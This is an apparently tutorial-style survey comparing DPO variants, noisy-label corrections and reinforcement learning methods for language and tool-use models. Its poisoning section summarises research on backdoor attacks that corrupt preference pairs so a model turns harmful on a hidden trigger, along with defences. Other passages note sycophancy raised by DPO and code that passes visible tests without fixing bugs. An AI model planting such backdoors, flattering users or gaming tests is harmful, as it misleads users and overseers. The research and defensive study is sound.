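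Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of correcting the loss. Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss at margin $m$. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as probably but not certainly right. Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the expected effect of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m),\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

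Averaged over random errors, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. The corrections change each pair's weight in the gradient, shown here for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Loss | Weight | At $m=0$ | At $m=2.2$ | At $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$ | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Robust DPO | $\sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

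Conservative DPO raises the margin up to 2.2 and lowers it beyond that, which also keeps margins finite when labels are unanimous. Robust DPO makes a stronger update on every pair, including mislabelled ones, and relies on correct labels being more common than wrong ones.

The robust weight never falls below 0.125 here, however large the margin grows. If the network can memorise each label separately, the loss on a pair has no minimum. This calls for caution because Rafailov and colleagues found that a fixed weight made their unlikelihood-trained model write nonsense. Early stopping or another limit on the margin should reduce the risk.

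Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which has a maximum of 1. They also applied both corrections to the reward model in RLHF.

| Loss | DPO | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% wrong | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Conservative, 40% wrong | 0.83 | 0.87 |
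| Robust, 40% wrong | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In this test, having a separate reward model didn't protect RLHF from errors. The robust correction helped both methods, while the conservative one helped only RLHF. But the task was simple, and the errors were random by design.

The differences were smaller on real dialogue data with an unknown error rate. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. Chowdhury and colleagues chose $\varepsilon=0.1$ because it worked best for robust DPO, then used the same value for conservative DPO, which may have put the conservative version at a disadvantage.

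Robust DPO corrects the loss for wrong labels, but it doesn't restore the information lost to those errors. For a simplified class of policies, it needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with correct labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Both corrections also assume the same error rate for every pair, but people probably make more mistakes when the two responses are similar in quality. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error probability for each pair. It gives no weight to a pair with an estimated probability of 50%, and above 50% it can train on the reversed label. This should work better when errors are concentrated in kinds of pairs that the method can identify, but a poor estimate could reverse correct labels.

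### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker who controls some of the data can choose which labels to corrupt, perhaps to plant a backdoor that makes the model behave harmfully only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on DPO with three models of about 7 billion parameters. Corrupting 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212 of 42,537, was enough if the attacker picked pairs with a strong influence on training. Rando and Tramèr had earlier found that attacks on PPO-based RLHF required corrupting about 4%.

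These figures don't show that DPO is eight times as vulnerable, because Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't run PPO themselves. DPO also needed 4% to 5% when the pairs were chosen at random, so the difference appears only with selected pairs. Rando and Tramèr had tried a different way of selecting pairs against RLHF, but it didn't help the attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF offer some protection, but testing this would require comparable attacks on both methods.

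Training length mattered a great deal. GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 model's answers for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Corrupted pairs | After two passes | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, chosen at random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected for influence | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, chosen at random | 2.45 | 3.43 |

After two training passes, the selected pairs had barely more effect than random ones. A higher $\beta$ also weakened the attacks. Most DPO recipes use a single pass, which should help limit such attacks, although none of these tests used current models or settings. Attacks without a trigger were much harder and required poisoning about 25% of the data, even with selected pairs.

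Standard filters for unusual training examples missed most of the corrupted pairs. Controlling who can edit prompts and labels, and recording where each pair came from, is therefore likely to be more reliable than searching for corrupted pairs afterwards. *PoisonBench* (2024) extends such tests to several DPO variants, including one designed for noisy labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence that doesn't try to find the corrupted pairs. For a policy whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, reversing a label always shifts that pair's gradient by

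$$\beta\,\big[\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big]$$

where $\psi$ is the list of features. The shift is the same at every point in training, so a defender can calculate in advance which labels would do the most damage if someone had reversed them. The defence removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible shifts, or gives them less weight, where $K$ is the highest number of corrupted labels the defender expects.

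Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 pairs and measured the KL divergence from a policy trained on the correct labels. When the attack targeted the most influential pairs, removing pairs reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Removing pairs helped only slightly against an attack designed to steer the policy towards a chosen target. With the same penalty on drift added in both cases, the divergence was 0.118 with removal and 0.130 without it.

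The guarantees don't cover full language models, and the main experiments used simple policies built on fixed text features. The defence also discards good data, because it removes the pairs whose responses differ most. The filter against likelihood displacement removes pairs whose responses are too similar, so using both could leave few pairs.

### What this suggests for tool use

Lin and colleagues tested chat and summarisation, while Razin and colleagues added maths and code. Neither group tested tool calls, so any conclusion about tools is an inference from their results.

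Renaming a tool or changing the layout of its arguments changes the tokens but not the decision. How much this affects the implicit reward's accuracy should depend on where the two responses in a pair differ. For example, the shop might rename its edit function from `edit_order` to `update_item`. If one call sets the jacket's size to large and the other to extra large, both contain the new name and still differ in the size argument, so the implicit reward has a good chance of ranking them correctly. If the choice is between two tools that both have new names, the tokens that distinguish the calls are unfamiliar, and the implicit reward is more likely to rank them incorrectly.

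The theorem probably overstates this danger. A tool-using model can normally copy a new tool's name from the list in its prompt, but the theorem assumes fixed representations and single-token responses, which don't capture this copying. Varying the format in Agentic-DPO made the policy more accurate on tasks with changed tool names. This fits the inference, but the experiment didn't measure the implicit reward.

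Some changes should do less harm. A shop may receive thousands of new requests while its tools stay the same, which resembles the setting where Im and Li found good generalisation. Adding a new line of products with the same tools is closer to a change of subject, where the implicit reward often did about as well as the explicit reward model.

Label errors in tool-use data may also be harder to correct than random ones. In the earlier example, judging each action by a single continuation reversed the labels on about 22% of the pairs. If those errors were random, training would need about three times as many pairs, by the formula above. But a mistake that the model always makes after a good action causes label errors that aren't random, and neither correction would fix them.

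### Measuring the gap on a new dataset

A developer can measure the gap with one DPO run, one reward model run and a few sets of held-out pairs. The procedure below adapts Razin and colleagues' design and adds checks for tool calls and label errors.

1. **Hold out whole prompts or tasks.** If two pairs come from the same task, keep them on the same side of the split. Aim for about 1,000 test pairs, because with 200 pairs an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points.

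2. **Train both rewards from the same SFT model on the same pairs.** Tune the learning rate for each separately, and check that both fit the training pairs about equally well. Repeat each run with three random seeds if the budget allows.

3. **Score the implicit reward in the form used for training.** If the DPO loss divided log-ratios by length, the score should do so too. For trajectories, leave out the tokens that tools and customers wrote.

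4. **Make a reworded copy of the test set.** Ask a strong model to paraphrase both responses, then read a sample to check that their meaning hasn't changed. Razin and colleagues read 40 of their paraphrases and found one that was invalid. For tool calls, rename the tools in both the prompt and the calls, and change the layout of the arguments. The correct label stays the same.

5. **Add a set from a new subject.** This could be another department of the shop or a group of tools missing from the training data. Keep its results separate, because an average could hide a gain on new subjects and a loss on new wording.

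6. **Estimate the label errors.** Have someone who knows the task relabel a random sample of test pairs. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward will score only 90%, and a true gap of 10 points will look like 8.

7. **Compare the rewards pair by pair.** Suppose both rank 650 of 1,000 pairs correctly, only the explicit reward is right on 110, and only the implicit reward is right on 60. The accuracies are 76% and 71%. The standard error of the 5-point gap is about 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 170 pairs on which the rewards disagree are also the most useful ones to read.

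## Choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning

A reward that ranks responses less accurately can still produce a good policy, so comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning also have to test the resulting policies. In the first experiments, DPO did better than PPO. Later studies with better-tuned PPO found the opposite, though the gap was small on most tasks other than programming. The few direct comparisons on tool use have mostly been close.

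### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with ones written by people. When both policies always chose the most probable next token, the DPO policy won about 61% of the comparisons and the PPO policy 57%. When sampling was more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untrained model, while DPO's fell less. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time, though two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

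The same policies then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, even though PPO had trained on extra, unlabelled Reddit posts.

The evidence on dialogue was weaker. Rafailov and colleagues tried an existing PPO model but couldn't get it to beat a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with no fine-tuning. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method, which is far too slow for ordinary use.

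These results made DPO popular, but they came from models with at most 6 billion parameters. PPO also has many settings, so a poor PPO result may be due more to the settings than to the method.

### What better-tuned PPO achieved

Xu and colleagues showed how much the settings matter. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a set of programming problems with tests, and rewarded it for programs that passed. The table shows the share of problems solved within five attempts as they made changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

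| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

An advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected, and normalising puts the advantages in a batch on a common scale. The moving reference policy slowly follows the trained one, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the policy close to the SFT model throughout training. Without these changes, PPO made the model far worse than it was after SFT. A comparison between DPO and that version of PPO would have favoured DPO.

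Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue, safety and code, using the improved PPO. Iterative DPO generates new responses between rounds of training. The dialogue and safety rows use a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the code rows use Code Llama.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
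| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the same safety prompts | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On the safety task, DPO involved a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The row above is for DPO trained without pairs in which both answers were safe. Including those pairs raised helpfulness to 2.46 but lowered the share of safe answers to 80.8%.

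The code results need more caution. After one pass over stored correct and incorrect programs, the DPO model wrote meaningless code on CodeContests. That looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method, and a lower learning rate or an added SFT term might have prevented it. The APPS result is harder to dismiss, because iterative DPO learned from the model's own programs, labelled by the same tests that PPO used. When none of those programs passed, though, the chosen response was a solution from the dataset, and the model might never have written anything like it. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than with SFT.

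Xu and colleagues attribute much of DPO's weakness to a mismatch between the preference data and the policy's own responses. When they started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it on the safety dataset, only 55.4% of its answers were safe with DPO, compared with 99.5% with PPO. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%. Generating new responses and labelling them with a reward model raised it to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

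In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison and found a smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using the same pairs for DPO and for PPO's reward model. They averaged the scores over six skills, measured with 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
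| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO overall in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. Its largest gains were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm, as DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

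PPO can also learn from prompts that nobody has labelled, as long as the reward model can judge the answers. Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a maths test, to raise accuracy on that test from 46% to 62%. But adding prompts can also lower overall performance. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, PPO with the large reward model averaged 65.8, against 64.1 for DPO. Adding maths and coding prompts to the same PPO recipe lowered the average to 58.9.

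Developers at the same institute later had to choose between the methods for a model they were releasing. *Tulu 3* reports that PPO, without much tuning, scored slightly below DPO in their tests. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. They chose DPO for training on preferences and kept PPO for tasks with verifiable rewards.

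### Online and iterative DPO

DPO doesn't have to use a fixed dataset. Online and iterative DPO repeat the following steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model, a judge or a program that checks the outcome.
3. Pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.
4. Train on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

Iterative DPO makes a large set of preference pairs before each round, whereas online DPO makes new pairs for every batch, though some researchers use the two names loosely. Both methods give the policy feedback on its own responses, which reduces the coverage problem. Neither needs a value function, and each update is still supervised.

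Both versions lose some of DPO's simplicity, because the policy has to generate text and something has to label it. If the labeller is a reward model, its errors carry over into the pairs. Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, but the DPO loss uses only which response scored higher, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8 has the same effect as one scored 0.9 and 0.1.

In the dialogue test above, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. It also made the model safer but no more helpful, and it failed on code. Iterative DPO is a sensible next step when ordinary DPO stops improving, but it can't be relied on to match PPO.

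### Why a separate reward model can help

The advantage of two-stage training is surprising in theory. A reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do. Sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements either. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two approaches give the same policy under idealised conditions, then ran experiments to find out why their results differ in practice.

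The experiments used one task, summarising Reddit posts, and Pythia models of several sizes. The offline DPO policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Offline and online training used the same DPO loss and settings, so only the data differed. Online DPO performed clearly better, and it also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same human labels.

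| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training simply takes more steps | Give offline DPO a second pass | Online DPO still did better |
| It keeps closer to the reference policy | Use the same form of penalty in both | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts for online DPO | Almost no gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only the SFT model's own summaries as data | Online DPO still improved the offline policy |

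Swamy and colleagues conclude that a good reward is often simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can learn a good rule for judging summaries from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well under that simple rule, while offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that match no simple reward.

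If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. They also replaced human preferences with a score for word overlap with one reference summary. Predicting that score requires learning the reference text, and a model that has learned the text can write it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test. In the ordinary task, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 points as they reduced the amount of preference data.

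The experiments cover one kind of task, with GPT-4o as the judge. Part of the explanation is also disputed. Swamy and colleagues think DPO's implicit reward ranks held-out pairs less accurately because it has to learn how to write good responses. Razin and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy in their Hamiltonian cycle experiment, but they compared only rankings, not the quality of the policies' responses.

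### Comparisons on tool use

Swamy and colleagues also predict that online training should have a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, including those for tool-using models. Comparisons with DPO so far don't support this prediction. Agentic-DPO matched GRPO on τ-bench, and each of its training steps took about an eighth of the time. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a language model wrote plans for an agent to carry out. The agent's success rate was 21% when the planner was fine-tuned with DPO and 18% with GRPO, a small difference from a single experiment. The developers attribute it to the fact that choosing between plans is, in their view, naturally a matter of pairwise comparison.

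These results may not contradict the theory. Agentic-DPO compares one action at a time and takes the right action from an expert, so the policy doesn't have to discover a long plan. Each training example is therefore closer to the two-word summary than to the full one. With GRPO, the policy has to discover good sequences of actions itself, which is slower but doesn't require an expert to supply them.

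Developers who choose reinforcement learning must also choose an algorithm. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on tool calls in several languages, with the same rewards and training budget. GRPO got 66.9% of the calls right and PPO 58.4%. Whether such a call is correct depends on only a few tokens, the values of the arguments. GRPO compares attempts at the same request, which differ mainly in those values.

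*AgentArk* (2026) found almost no difference between PPO and GRPO when a reward model scored the steps of a model's reasoning. PPO averaged about half a point higher on GSM8K and 0.1 points higher on a set of medical questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends GRPO for right-or-wrong rewards or limited compute, and PPO for finer-grained scores from a reward model. Both experiments fit that advice. GRPO may save little compute, though, because it may generate eight responses to a prompt where PPO generates one.

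### How recent open models use DPO

Many recent open recipes use both methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning based on GRPO. *Olmo 3* gives the scores after each stage. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these include scores after a longer reinforcement learning run, released as Olmo 3.1. The last row averages all 17 scores for that model.

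| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, maths | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval, chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

DPO added 2.0 points, slightly more than the first reinforcement learning run. It helped most with chat and programming and made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss, but the longer run removed the whole gain in chat. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 62.2 to 64.3 with DPO and to 67.1 with reinforcement learning.

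Reinforcement learning improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it came straight after SFT, but it used far more compute than DPO. A DPO job used 64 GPUs for at most 18 hours, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning extension that produced Olmo 3.1 used 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

A DPO stage can also leave side effects that later training doesn't remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. In half of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, the preferred answer was simply the one from a large Qwen model, and the rejected answer came from a small one. Training only on those pairs raised the rate more than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

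Other developers have arranged the stages differently. Lambert reports that Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used DPO on reasoning traces after SFT. Liquid AI's LFM2 used length-normalised DPO on partly online data, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Lambert lists a single offline stage that combined DPO with a loss for responses marked good or bad. But NVIDIA did not use DPO to train the released Nano model in that family.

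In a 2026 lecture, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". A fixed dataset limits what the policy can learn, and most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Lambert thinks DPO works best in recipes like Olmo 3's, where the training data come from many teacher models, and may add less in a cleaner recipe. This is one expert's judgement, but Lambert worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and the results above mostly agree with it.

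The case for DPO is that few projects are trying to build the best model in the world. A team with one machine can try many DPO datasets in the time one PPO run takes, and Ivison and colleagues found that better data improved models more than a better algorithm did. Lambert agrees that the base model and the data matter far more than the choice of loss. DPO is also well suited to correcting a known fault, such as the invented tool calls in NVIDIA's experiment.

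### Five questions to ask before choosing

The order of these questions follows from the evidence above, but the sample sizes and thresholds are rough judgements.

1. Can a program check the outcome? If it can, reinforcement learning can use the result directly as a reward. A person should first judge about 50 attempts and compare the verdicts with the program's. The two could disagree about the unconfirmed edit in the jacket example, for instance. If no reliable check is possible, preference pairs are the better starting point.

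2. Can the model practise in the environment? Reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts in a copy of the software that resets each time, often with a simulated user. Slow tools add up. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *VERLTOOL*, measured 193 seconds to generate one batch of search tasks when every attempt waited for the slowest. Letting each attempt continue as soon as its own tool replied cut this to 98 seconds. Over 500 batches, the change would save about 13 hours. The model also has to succeed sometimes. With eight attempts per task and a 30% success rate, 94% of groups contain both successes and failures, so GRPO has something to compare. At a 1% success rate, only 8% do.

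3. Do expert records cover the states where the model goes wrong? Take 50 of the model's failures, find the first serious mistake in each, and look for a similar state in the records. If most have a match, DPO on single decisions can use the expert's action as the chosen one. If few do, the model needs practice in the environment or someone has to write new examples.

4. What is the compute budget? PPO took 14 times as much machine time as DPO in the Tülu 3 comparison, and generating conversations with tools can take longer still. A DPO run is cheap enough to try first, even when reinforcement learning will follow. If the DPO model already meets the project's target, the expensive stage isn't needed.

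5. How reliable are the labels? Have someone who knows the task relabel 200 pairs without seeing the original labels. If agreement is poor, collect better labels before training with either method. If the labels are good but few, train a reward model and compare it with the implicit reward on held-out pairs, including reworded ones. A clear lead for the reward model is a reason to use it for online DPO or PPO. Which one wins can also depend on what each network is able to represent, as Shi and colleagues showed in four cases.

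#### A customer service model for a small shop

Suppose the online shop has 6,000 conversations in which experienced staff handled orders correctly, and can use one machine with eight GPUs for a week. A program can compare the final order with the correct one but can't determine whether the customer agreed to the change. The shop has no simulated customer, and experimenting on real ones would be unacceptable.

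The shop should start with SFT on the staff's conversations and then use DPO on single decisions, as Agentic-DPO does. Staff should read a sample of the preference pairs, and some pairs need to show when the model should ask a question or decline.

The weak point is recovery from mistakes the staff never made, so the shop would need to write conversations showing that recovery itself. If it later built a simulated customer and a program that checks for confirmation, it could use reinforcement learning.

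#### A model that fixes bugs

A software company wants to train a model to fix bugs in its code. The company has thousands of past bugs with tests, a separate copy of the code for every attempt, and 200 GPUs for a month. It has few records of how its engineers found each bug, but the model already fixes about 30% of them.

Here GRPO is the natural choice after SFT, because the tests provide the reward, nearly every group of eight attempts gives the algorithm something to compare, and the model can find repairs that no engineer recorded. A short DPO stage beforehand is worth testing on a small scale, because such a stage improved the later reinforcement learning in Olmo 3. The company should keep some tests hidden from the model and have engineers read a sample of the repairs, since code can pass the visible tests without fixing the fault.

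If the model fixed only 1% of the bugs, the company would spend most of the same budget on groups in which all eight attempts failed. It would do better to start with easier bugs, or to pay its engineers to record a few hundred repairs for SFT.
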